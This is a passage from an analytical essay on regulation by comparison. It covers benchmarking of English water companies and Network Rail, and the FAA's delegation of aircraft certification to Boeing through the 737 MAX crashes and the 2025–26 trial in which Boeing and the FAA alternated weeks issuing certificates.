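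This was a first-stage decision, so the CMA needed to find only a realistic prospect of harm, and it gave significant weight to the opinion of Ofwat, which had its own methods to defend. The evidence suggests that losing one comparator in sixteen does modest damage. The case for a special regime rests more on the combined effect of several modest mergers. In early 2022 the CMA accepted undertakings from Pennon instead of opening a full investigation.

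A merged company can promise to keep separate accounts for the areas it has bought, but the managers of those areas will no longer be independent of one another. If one board decides how both areas maintain their pipes, their costs will tend to move together, and the regulator will learn less each year from comparing them.

### What the comparisons missed

Ofwat had sixteen companies to compare, but it still drew severe criticism. After years of public anger over sewage spills and debt, the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the industry. The review's *Final Report* (Independent Water Commission, 2025) concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on data and statistical models and had taken too little account of each company's circumstances. It also concluded that Ofwat had not properly overseen how companies built and maintained their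 infrastructure and managed their finances.

Comparison shows which company is worse than the others, but not whether all of them are doing badly. If five companies each spend about 100 per household but need to spend 120 to stop their pipes decaying, none of them stands out. Ofwat based its allowances largely on past spending, so too little maintenance in one period could lead to too small an allowance in the next. In 2008 it had the companies revalue all their assets, the only full revaluation since privatisation in 1989. Ofwat expected the estimated cost of wear and tear to fall, but the figures implied a significant rise. It was not satisfied with the companies' evidence and adjusted the charges of only some of them. Scotland later changed how it funds the replacement of pipes and plants, and found that planned investment had been meeting only 40 percent of the need.

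Weak companies complained instead that allowances based on the best performers left them without the money to catch up, so they fell further behind. Ofwat does accept claims for special circumstances, and these grew from under 1 percent of running and maintenance spending in its 2019 review to about 6.5 percent in 2024. But it also cut Thames Water's allowed return, which cost the company £141 million, over a business plan that asked for more maintenance money. Ofwat said that Thames had not given enough evidence, though Thames had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's own measures. The company that most needs extra money also has the most to gain by exaggerating, and a statistical model cannot distinguish need from exaggeration. Telling them apart requires inspecting the pipes, but the Commission found that neither Ofwat nor the other water regulators routinely inspected projects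 to check that companies had delivered them.

Companies and investors supplied much of the Commission's evidence on these points, and they would gain from looser benchmarks. Ofwat disputed some of it, saying it had not rejected any scheme on affordability grounds in its 2019 review. The Commission wanted to keep industry-wide benchmarking, which it thought necessary to stop monopolies from abusing their position. It recommended a team of supervisors for each company, whose judgement would be given "broadly equal weight" to the statistical models.

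This would bring English water closer to the position of a regulator with one firm. A supervisor judging whether Thames needs new mains will rely more on Thames for information than would a statistician comparing sixteen sets of accounts. The Commission heard that regulators had sometimes struggled to get information they were entitled to, and proposed a licence condition requiring companies to be open and cooperative. It also suggested publishing an account of how supervision works and having all the teams use common methods, partly to reduce the risk of capture.

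The government accepted most of the argument. In its policy paper *A New Vision for Water* (2026), the environment department, Defra, promised to abolish Ofwat and merge its work with that of the drinking-water inspectorate and the water functions of two environmental agencies. The new regulator would keep benchmarking as an important tool, alongside supervisors who know each company. In November, Parliament's EFRA Committee tentatively supported the new regulator in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), but was particularly worried about capture. It asked for strict recruitment rules, audits by Defra and independent analysis from regional water authorities.

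Ofwat is still in place. The existing regulators keep their full powers until the new body exists, which requires an Act of Parliament. On 2 December 2026 the opposition Liberal Democrats complained in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* that ministers had still not published the bill they had promised for that year.

### One rail network

The simplest way to regulate a single supplier by comparison is to use a neighbour's companies, as Scotland does. Scottish Water serves the whole country, and its regulator uses statistical models of the companies in England and Wales to check that it is about as efficient as they are. Those companies work in a similar climate and under laws with a common origin, and Ofwat requires them to publish detailed accounts. A large number of foreign firms is not enough. Germany has more than 5,000 water suppliers, but the Commission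 thought its system of municipal control too different to copy in England.

Network Rail, which the government owns, runs almost all of Britain's railway track and signalling, so its regulator has no similar British company to compare it with. It took over in 2002 from Railtrack, a private company that collapsed after a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in October 2000, killing four people. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) oversees both Network Rail's spending and its safety. ORR has judged Network Rail's efficiency by comparing the company's regions with one another, and the company with railways abroad and with its own past performance.

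Network Rail has had five regions since 2019, and ORR publishes their results on train performance, spending and the condition of the track. The regions share accounting rules and technical standards, so their figures are much easier to compare than those of separate companies. Kennedy and Smith (2004), in *Assessing the Efficient Cost of Sustaining Britain's Rail Network*, similarly compared Railtrack's seven zones. They found that the company could save money by spreading its best zones' practices to the others, and that the rise in costs after Hatfield had largely cancelled the productivity gains since privatisation.

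Comparing regions works well for finding a depot that takes twice as long as the others to replace a set of points. But it does not create the incentive in Shleifer's scheme, because a region that saves money has no shareholders to keep the savings. It also cannot reveal waste caused by headquarters. If the company's engineering standards require every region to replace rails five years too early, all five regions will look equally efficient. The firm also decides how it is divided into regions. ORR had planned the funding period that began in 2019 around eight geographic routes, and Network Rail reorganised them within months.

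Regulators can detect this kind of company-wide waste by comparing a firm with foreign railways. For its 2008 review, ORR and researchers at the University of Leeds analysed data from thirteen European rail networks between 1996 and 2006. Smith (2012), in *The Application of Stochastic Frontier Panel Models in Economic Regulation*, reports that the first results put Network Rail about 40 percent behind the best in efficiency. ORR used the findings to set a target, but asked for savings of only a little over a fifth in the following five years.

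Some of that caution was sensible. A railway replacing a lot of old track looks expensive next to one that did so a decade earlier, and Network Rail was still making up for years of neglect under Railtrack. Countries also differ in how busy their lines are, how many hours a night engineers can work on them and what they count as maintenance. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but thirteen railways provide too little data to adjust for many, a problem Ofwat had feared with fifteen water companies. The estimate was good evidence that Network Rail was expensive, but weaker evidence of how large the gap was.

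ORR can always compare the company with its own past, but this can be the most misleading comparison, because a firm that starts with bloated costs can improve for years and remain inefficient. After Hatfield, Railtrack and then Network Rail spent heavily on inspections and new rails, and costs rose steeply. In 2003 the regulator told Network Rail to cut its costs by 31 percent over five years. The company managed about 27 percent, a large improvement on the years just before. The 2008 comparison, which used figures up to the middle of that period, still showed the large gap with European railways.

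A firm also needs a reason to meet its target, even when the target is based on a good comparison. ORR's 2013 review assumed further savings of nearly a fifth, but Network Rail's efficiency fell in the first years of the period it covered. A private company's shareholders would have lost money, but Network Rail had no shareholders. Its debts moved onto the government's books in 2014, and nobody expected the government to let the tracks close.

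Train companies have partly made up for Network Rail's lack of rivals. They use the track every day, know which faults delay their trains and have had a financial interest in proving that Network Rail caused the delays. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would put Network Rail and most passenger services into one public body, Great British Railways, which would then employ many of Network Rail's critics at the train companies.

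### Comparing safety

Every company has costs every day, but serious accidents are rare, so accident records are a poor basis for ranking firms. Suppose a well-run company has a 5 percent chance of a major accident each year and a badly run one has a 10 percent chance. The well-run company has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a major accident, and the badly run one has a 59 percent chance. If a regulator initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, and then sees five years without a major accident, the regulator should still think there is a 43 percent chance that the company is badly run.

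Regulators therefore count smaller, more frequent failures that can lead to disaster, such as broken rails or trains passing a red signal. Such counts can work even with one firm, because a rising number is a warning without any comparison to other firms. In 1999 the rail regulator complained to Railtrack that broken rails were increasing. The warning was correct, but no response came in time to prevent the derailment at Hatfield the next year.

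Comparing companies can show that a standard is achievable. Each year the Environment Agency gives England's nine large water and sewerage companies up to four stars for environmental performance. In the 2025 ratings, as listed by the Liberal Democrats, Severn Trent received four stars, four companies received two, and Southern, South West, Thames and Yorkshire received one. A one-star company can't easily argue that nobody could meet the Agency's standards, because Severn Trent met them. If England had a single water company, run like Thames, the Agency would find that argument much harder to refute.

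However, firms usually report these failures themselves, and a league table gives them a reason to report fewer. In 2011 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, reviewed injury reports by Network Rail and its contractors. It estimated that they had failed to report 500 to 600 injuries to workers over about five years, and blamed much of this on pressure to meet targets for low injury rates. Cost figures can also mislead, but they are easier to check because auditors can trace payments through a company's accounts, while an unrecorded injury leaves little evidence. The EFRA Committee raised a similar concern about water companies and asked for better verification of the data they supply.

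Safety regulators can also use a fixed limit, which does not require a second firm for comparison. Drinking water, for example, has to meet legal limits on contaminants, and the committee considered it one of the few parts of the English water system that work relatively well. Regulators can set these limits independently because toxicologists outside the water industry study what makes people ill. But if the firm that designed a product has most of the knowledge about what is safe, a fixed limit may depend on that firm's own analysis.

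Even then, the regulator can compare two sets of inspectors working on the same product. The FAA did this when it and Boeing issued safety certificates for new airliners in alternate weeks.

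## How the FAA delegated certification to Boeing, up to the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's employees could issue those certificates because the FAA had authorised them to act on its behalf. The US government has relied on private people to inspect aircraft since at least 1927. The practice drew severe criticism after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had left Boeing to certify the flight-control software that, in both crashes, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots could not recover.

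### Why the FAA delegates

Before airlines can fly a new model, the FAA must find that its design meets federal safety rules and issue a type certificate. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified people outside government. According to the rule that created the current system (FAA, 2005), the agency's predecessor began appointing individual "designees" in the 1940s, such as engineers who approved designs and pilots who examined other pilots. In the 1950s, when the industry was growing quickly, the government started delegating to whole companies as well, at first for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

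The FAA delegates certification mainly because of its workload. Its certification work grew fivefold in fifty years, according to a 1993 GAO report, and the agency expected demand to keep growing faster than its resources. A manufacturer's engineers also know their own product better than a visiting inspector, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. If the company handles routine items, the agency's staff can concentrate on designs that are new or especially dangerous. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

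In 2005 the FAA considered approvals by delegated companies to be as good as its own. The agency was judging programmes it ran itself, and fatal design faults are so rare that accident records would not easily have revealed a mistake in its judgement.

### Letting the company choose

The 2005 rule replaced several older programmes with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA grants the authorisation to a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to examine and approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, known at the time as authorised representatives.

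Boeing engineers had approved Boeing designs long before the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program in 2005, and they had always had a conflict of interest. But under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer, and a contact at the agency supervised the engineer's work. Under the ODA program, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers and advisers also came between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the MAX's certification. The panel concluded that these layers of management prevented representatives from freely raising concerns with the agency.

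A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. But the FAA was slow to act under the old system. In one case, more than three years passed between its first concerns about a designee's work and its decision not to renew the appointment, and the agency has very rarely removed a designee.

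The FAA denied that the ODA was a form of self-certification. Legally, representatives act independently of their employer when they do the agency's work, and the FAA can withdraw the authorisation at any time and for any reason. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) also requires the company to protect unit members from interference and conflicting duties, and allows the FAA to inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time.

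These protections work only if the FAA finds out about interference, and the people who experience it depend on the company for their pay. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the results but told the House committee they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

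In 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company. In a settlement that December, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and promised that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. It could owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations, so the fines were probably too small to change its behaviour much. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a later $1.21 million settlement covered two more cases, both alleging undue pressure on or interference with unit members.

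Of the 36 organisations and individuals who commented on the proposed ODA rule, 14 opposed it, including unions that represented FAA staff, and 11 supported it, including aircraft and engine makers. Several opponents wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. General Electric's aircraft engine business, which had belonged to the advisory committee that developed recommendations for the rule, was pleased that the FAA had kept to the spirit of those recommendations.

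### From application to certificate

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general for the FAA's parent department. Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 1967 certificate for the first 737. For an amended certificate, the FAA examines only what is new and what the changes affect, so Boeing did not have to certify the rest of the aircraft again.

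The company and the FAA then agree on certification plans. Each covers one part or aspect of the aircraft and sets out how the company will show that it meets the rules, for example by calculation or test flight. The MAX had 93 plans, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel of aviation experts whom Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed after the crashes.

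Next, the FAA decides which plans to retain for its own engineers and which to delegate to the company's unit. In principle, it retains anything new or critical to safety. But at this early stage the company knows far more about the design than anyone else, and the special committee found that Boeing's information played a key role in the FAA's choices. A regulator can't easily choose to examine a feature closely if the company hasn't told it that the feature matters.

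Boeing's engineers then produce the evidence. If the FAA has retained a plan, its staff judge whether the evidence shows that the design complies. If it has delegated the plan, an authorised representative judges this on the FAA's behalf. FAA pilots take part in some test flights, and a separate FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, works out how much training airline pilots will need. The company's unit may not issue an approval until the FAA has made every finding it reserved for itself.

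The FAA can change the division of work during a project. According to the inspector general, whose figures the House committee used, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 items (32 percent) to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent) by November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX. Because a minor item counts the same as the flight controls, Boeing's share of the important decisions may have grown by more or less than these percentages. The special committee's count for the start of the project was 35 of 93.

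The special committee attributed the rising share of delegated items to the FAA's growing confidence in the design, in the risk analyses and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. The House committee blamed a staff shortage. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes. An overstretched office has to delegate work whether or not its confidence has grown, so the increase fits both explanations.

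Other evidence suggests that staffing mattered. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff warned that the office was focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. In 2019, an FAA employee complained in a memo that managers were delegating a safety assessment for the Boeing 787 simply because the agency couldn't keep up with the delivery schedule. Unions have an interest in more hiring, and the memo is one person's opinion, but both match the staffing figures. The FAA kept the formal authority to decide, but much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority had passed to Boeing.

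### The software that became more powerful

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and was under great pressure to limit costs and keep to its schedule. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To address this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

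Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so an FAA requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing later included the finding in at least six internal documents. At least four authorised representatives knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

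In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes record a concern that if they emphasised that it was a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the participants had only agreed to keep the name, but its letter left out the part of the minutes about outsiders. Because the FAA is more likely to retain a new function for its own review, the description could affect how closely anyone outside Boeing examined the system.

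Test flights then showed that the MAX did not handle well enough near a stall to meet the FAA's requirements. On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6. Boeing did not then analyse what would happen if the more powerful system failed. One of the two managers, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

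Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. Some people at the FAA knew about it, but not those who most needed to. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its request with the approval of the redesign.

| FAA office | Its work on the MAX | Knew about the redesign before the first crash? |
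|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training and review of the manual | No |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Certification plans and oversight of Boeing's unit | No |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | Yes, but did not tell the other offices |

Several authorised representatives had noticed the dangers. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft, a representative questioned whether other pilots could cope. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concern on to the FAA.

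The FAA at first retained responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. Boeing never submitted certification documents for the changes that made MCAS more powerful, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 sent false readings to the flight computer, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA's Boeing office learned about the 2016 redesign only after this crash. The Department of Transportation OIG found in a 2021 audit that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six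 minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Separating delegation from concealment

Boeing's silence could have misled the FAA even without delegation. If FAA engineers had kept the job of reviewing the MCAS documents but Boeing had not updated them, the engineers would have reviewed the weaker version of the system. The House committee, drawing on the international panel's work, thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. Boeing might therefore have prevented the crashes by telling the FAA those details, even if its unit had kept all its delegated work.

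But delegation made it easier for the FAA to remain unaware of the MCAS redesign. The agency's flight-test staff learned about it because they took part in tests it affected. The FAA's Boeing office had delegated the work on MCAS and relied on Boeing to report any changes. An engineer from that office who was still reviewing the system would have been more likely to hear about the redesign and ask for a new failure analysis, though one with too many other plans to review might still have missed it.

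Delegation also meant that the FAA relied on individual representatives who had no specific duty to report concerns about a design still under development. The ODA regulations require the company to notify the FAA of unsafe conditions in products that its unit has approved. Some of the representatives who kept quiet therefore broke no rule. A representative who wanted to report a concern would have had to bypass colleagues who had already dismissed it and managers who controlled contact with the agency.

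Boeing and its representatives also concealed a known fault after certification. In August 2017, Boeing told its software supplier that the alert that should warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorised representative, who under the ODA was supposed to represent the FAA, agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault without telling the FAA or the airlines.

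The FAA's test-flight staff failed to tell their colleagues about the redesign, and neither delegation nor concealment explains why. The rules for amended certificates also contributed, because they focused attention on individual changes rather than how the changes worked together. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft models.

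The earlier case of the 787 shows that delegation can fail even when the FAA knows about a danger. The plane used lithium batteries, which were known to catch fire more easily than older types. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the House committee, a colleague at the agency proposed enclosing them in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided an enclosure was unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the whole fleet, then required an enclosure like the one its engineer had proposed.

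### Whether the FAA was captured

In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture. The MCAS case alone is weak evidence of capture. The FAA's Boeing office did not know about the redesign, so its failure to object does not show that it put Boeing's interests first. Its ignorance is better evidence of dependence, because the office could not judge MCAS properly without information that only Boeing had.

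Stronger evidence comes from cases where FAA managers had the relevant information but overruled their own experts. Federal rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from fragments of a broken engine. In 1989, such fragments disabled the controls of a DC-10, which crashed, killing 112 people. Several FAA specialists thought the MAX's rudder cable was too exposed to engine fragments, and an expert panel and a review board agreed. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, opposed accepting the design, but management accepted it.

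The FAA also reversed itself over the 787. Boeing stopped putting copper foil, which protected the fuel tanks from lightning, on part of the wings. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before seeking approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA management allowed the change one week later. One FAA official believed Boeing had built the wings first so it could argue that a refusal would cost too much.

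FAA managers are entitled to overrule their experts and are sometimes right to, but the House committee objected that in the rudder case management had given no substantive and persuasive rebuttal. These decisions fit capture better than the MCAS case does. However, a strict test for capture would require establishing why the managers sided with Boeing, and the decisions alone do not establish that.

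Some FAA staff had similar suspicions. In a survey for the agency in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought external pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation responded, and employees with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

The House committee investigated only Boeing's ODA unit, so its report cannot show whether representatives at other manufacturers were more independent. The international panel made one comparison with other companies, which it had not reviewed thoroughly. It noted that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept some of its own certification plans, and that this did not seem to be common practice elsewhere.

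The inspector general's audit put more of the blame on the certification process, which it found inadequate even though the FAA and Boeing had followed it. FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying Boeing's designs with overseeing its unit, and the unit's structure did not give its members enough independence. These findings are compatible with capture, since an industry can help shape a weak process. But they also mean that the FAA could have missed the dangers of MCAS without any official bending the rules for Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. The auditors may not have had all the relevant information, because the Senate Commerce Committee had already reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes.

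The special committee was far more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including its use of designees, was effective and had contributed to a remarkable safety record. Between 1996 and 2019, deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers. Delegation was common throughout those years, so it is at least compatible with very safe flying. However, these figures also reflect better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and they leave out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The ODA itself was fully in place only from 2009.

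The special committee described its approach as collaborative. Its task was to improve the process, not to find fault. It asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new certificate, and reported that the experts consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate had allowed Boeing to leave out modern safety features. One was a system that displays faults to pilots and helps them decide which to deal with first. Boeing had argued that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA had granted an exception.

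## Taking delegation back and returning it: the FAA and Boeing, 2019 to 2026

A type certificate approves a design, but each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. Boeing's ODA unit, the employees who certify on the FAA's behalf, used to issue these certificates at the end of the production line. On 26 November 2019, while the 737 MAX was still grounded, the FAA reserved the authority to issue them for every new MAX to its own staff. It did the same for the 787 on 15 February 2022, after production faults had repeatedly delayed deliveries.

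The FAA let Boeing's unit keep other work, including engineering decisions about parts that don't match the approved design. In May 2025 it renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

### The 2020 reform act

Before the crashes, Congress had mostly wanted certification to be simpler and faster. The inquiries into the MAX shifted its attention to oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which partly reversed the 2005 rule that had let companies appoint their own representatives. Under the U.S. Code, a company that designs aircraft still proposes new members for its unit, but since January 2022 the FAA must approve them before they can join. The agency has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval at any time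 and for any reason, and may not delegate the decision to the company.

The act also bars supervisors at an airliner manufacturer from interfering with representatives' work for the FAA and sets civil penalties for those who do. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots.

Representatives still depend on Boeing for their pay. They must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA. This process worked poorly, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Until Boeing revised its procedures in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. It then cut this to seven days, but still left out details that the FAA needed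 to judge the company's investigations. The FAA was also slow, having closed only 14 of 34 allegations, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days.

Congress also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel, with members from NASA, unions, airlines, manufacturers and the FAA, held more than 250 interviews and published *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some interviewees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still punish a representative through salary or the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. The FAA accepted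 all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory had opened the panel, known as a door plug, to repair rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it shows three of its bolts missing.

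Only FAA staff had been allowed to certify new MAX aircraft since 2019, so one of them must have certified this one. Taking back this final check had not helped, probably because the cabin wall hides the bolts by the time an aircraft is ready for delivery. To catch the problem, an inspector would have had to see the door plug earlier or notice that the factory's records of the repair were incomplete.

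The FAA did inspect earlier stages of production, and more often than its own rules required. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when the rules called for 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the inspectors had no list of the ones they had already examined. They chose what to audit based largely on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times and could change its schedule without notice.

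They also treated most faults as isolated. Of 107 failures to comply with inspection and testing rules at the 737 factory, they classified three as systemic, a label that obliges Boeing to find the underlying cause. One of the faults they classified as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. About 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance on file came from Boeing's own disclosures. Such disclosure is welcome, but the FAA depended on it for most of what it knew about Boeing's non-compliance.

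The auditors' clearest example concerns first article inspections, in which a manufacturer measures an early part to show that its process can produce what the design requires. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had passed such an inspection, and it was the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first inspection on the 534th section it made. The FAA manager in charge of 787 production did not know that Boeing had been using sections that had not passed. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevent errors. Still, the FAA could have asked for the results at any time, and it did not require its inspectors to do so.

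In October 2024 the auditors concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing production was not effective, and made 16 recommendations. The FAA agreed to all of them, with target dates running to 2028. One was to set specific, measurable criteria that Boeing would have to meet before it could issue airworthiness certificates again. FAA officials had told the auditors that such criteria existed, but could not produce them.

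In August 2023, five months before the door-plug failure, some of those officials had already started a request to let Boeing certify both models again. The official who drafted it cited a steady improvement in quality. The auditors analysed that official's data and found that the average number of faults per 737 inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month, or nearly three in total since December 2020. Inspectors may also have been getting better at finding faults, but the figures don't show an improvement in quality. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

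They had one reasonable argument, which was that nobody could tell whether Boeing's changes to protect its representatives from pressure worked until the representatives started inspecting again.

### Certificates in alternate weeks

As a test, from 29 September 2025 the FAA had Boeing's representatives and its own inspectors alternate weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that employees could report problems without fear. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing's findings on production quality had been comparable to its own over eight months, and three days later Boeing regained full authority to issue certificates for both models.

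The trial gave the FAA a comparison that a regulator overseeing a single firm normally lacks. Unlike a comparison of water companies or railways, it needed no adjustment for local conditions, because the factories, workers and designs were the same from one week to the next. Any consistent difference in results would therefore probably have come from the inspectors. If Boeing's representatives had recorded half as many faults as the FAA's inspectors, the agency would have had good reason to keep the job. The similar results are evidence that Boeing's representatives were not simply approving aircraft without checking them properly.

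The strength of that evidence depends on figures the FAA left out of its announcement, such as how many aircraft each side certified and how many faults each found. The auditors' recommended criteria were due on 30 September 2025, the day after the trial began, but the FAA mentioned no criteria when it announced the trial or its result.

The FAA and Boeing could also find similar numbers of faults while both miss others. If each finds six on a typical aircraft, that could be all of them or only half. The FAA could estimate how many are missed by having both teams inspect the same aircraft separately. Suppose each team finds six faults, but only three are the same. Boeing's team has then caught half of the faults the FAA's team found, so it probably catches about half of all faults. That would put the total at about twelve, including three that neither team found. The estimate would be too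 low if some faults are hard for everyone to see. Alternating weeks can't provide such an estimate, because the two teams don't inspect the same aircraft.

The trial was also too short to reveal much about rare, dangerous faults. If one aircraft in 500 left the factory with a fault as serious as missing bolts, a team that certified 200 aircraft would have a 67 percent chance of not encountering one. Boeing also knew in advance which team would certify aircraft each week, so it could in principle have held back a troublesome aircraft until the other team's turn. Nothing suggests that it did, but assigning aircraft at random would have removed the doubt.

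A larger difficulty is that everyone at Boeing knew about the comparison, and the company stood to regain its authority if the results were good. Managers therefore had a strong reason not to interfere with the representatives while the comparison lasted. The FAA's comparison ended when Boeing passed, whereas in yardstick competition the comparison and the incentive continue year after year. Continuing to inspect a small random share of finished aircraft would have kept some of the incentive with little extra work.

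This matters most at the final inspection. FAA managers told the auditors that representatives are most likely to face pressure then, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft. Boeing used to be able to present an aircraft without notice and leave the representative too little time to inspect it properly. When the FAA took over, it made Boeing schedule inspections in advance. Keeping that rule for Boeing's own representatives would protect them even if no one compared their results.

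The case for returning the job rests partly on the trial and partly on where FAA inspectors are most useful. An inspector who is certifying finished aircraft is not watching workers close door plugs, and the Alaska Airlines failure suggests that watching them is more useful. The agency promised to continue its audits and inspections and to concentrate on earlier stages of production. On this argument, Boeing's representatives don't have to be quite as good as the FAA's inspectors, provided that the inspectors actually move to the stages where they can find more problems.

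### Foreign authorities

None of this tested how Boeing's unit approves designs. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so an aircraft could match that design and pass its final inspection but still have the fault that caused both crashes. The most independent check on Boeing's designs since 2019 has come from abroad.

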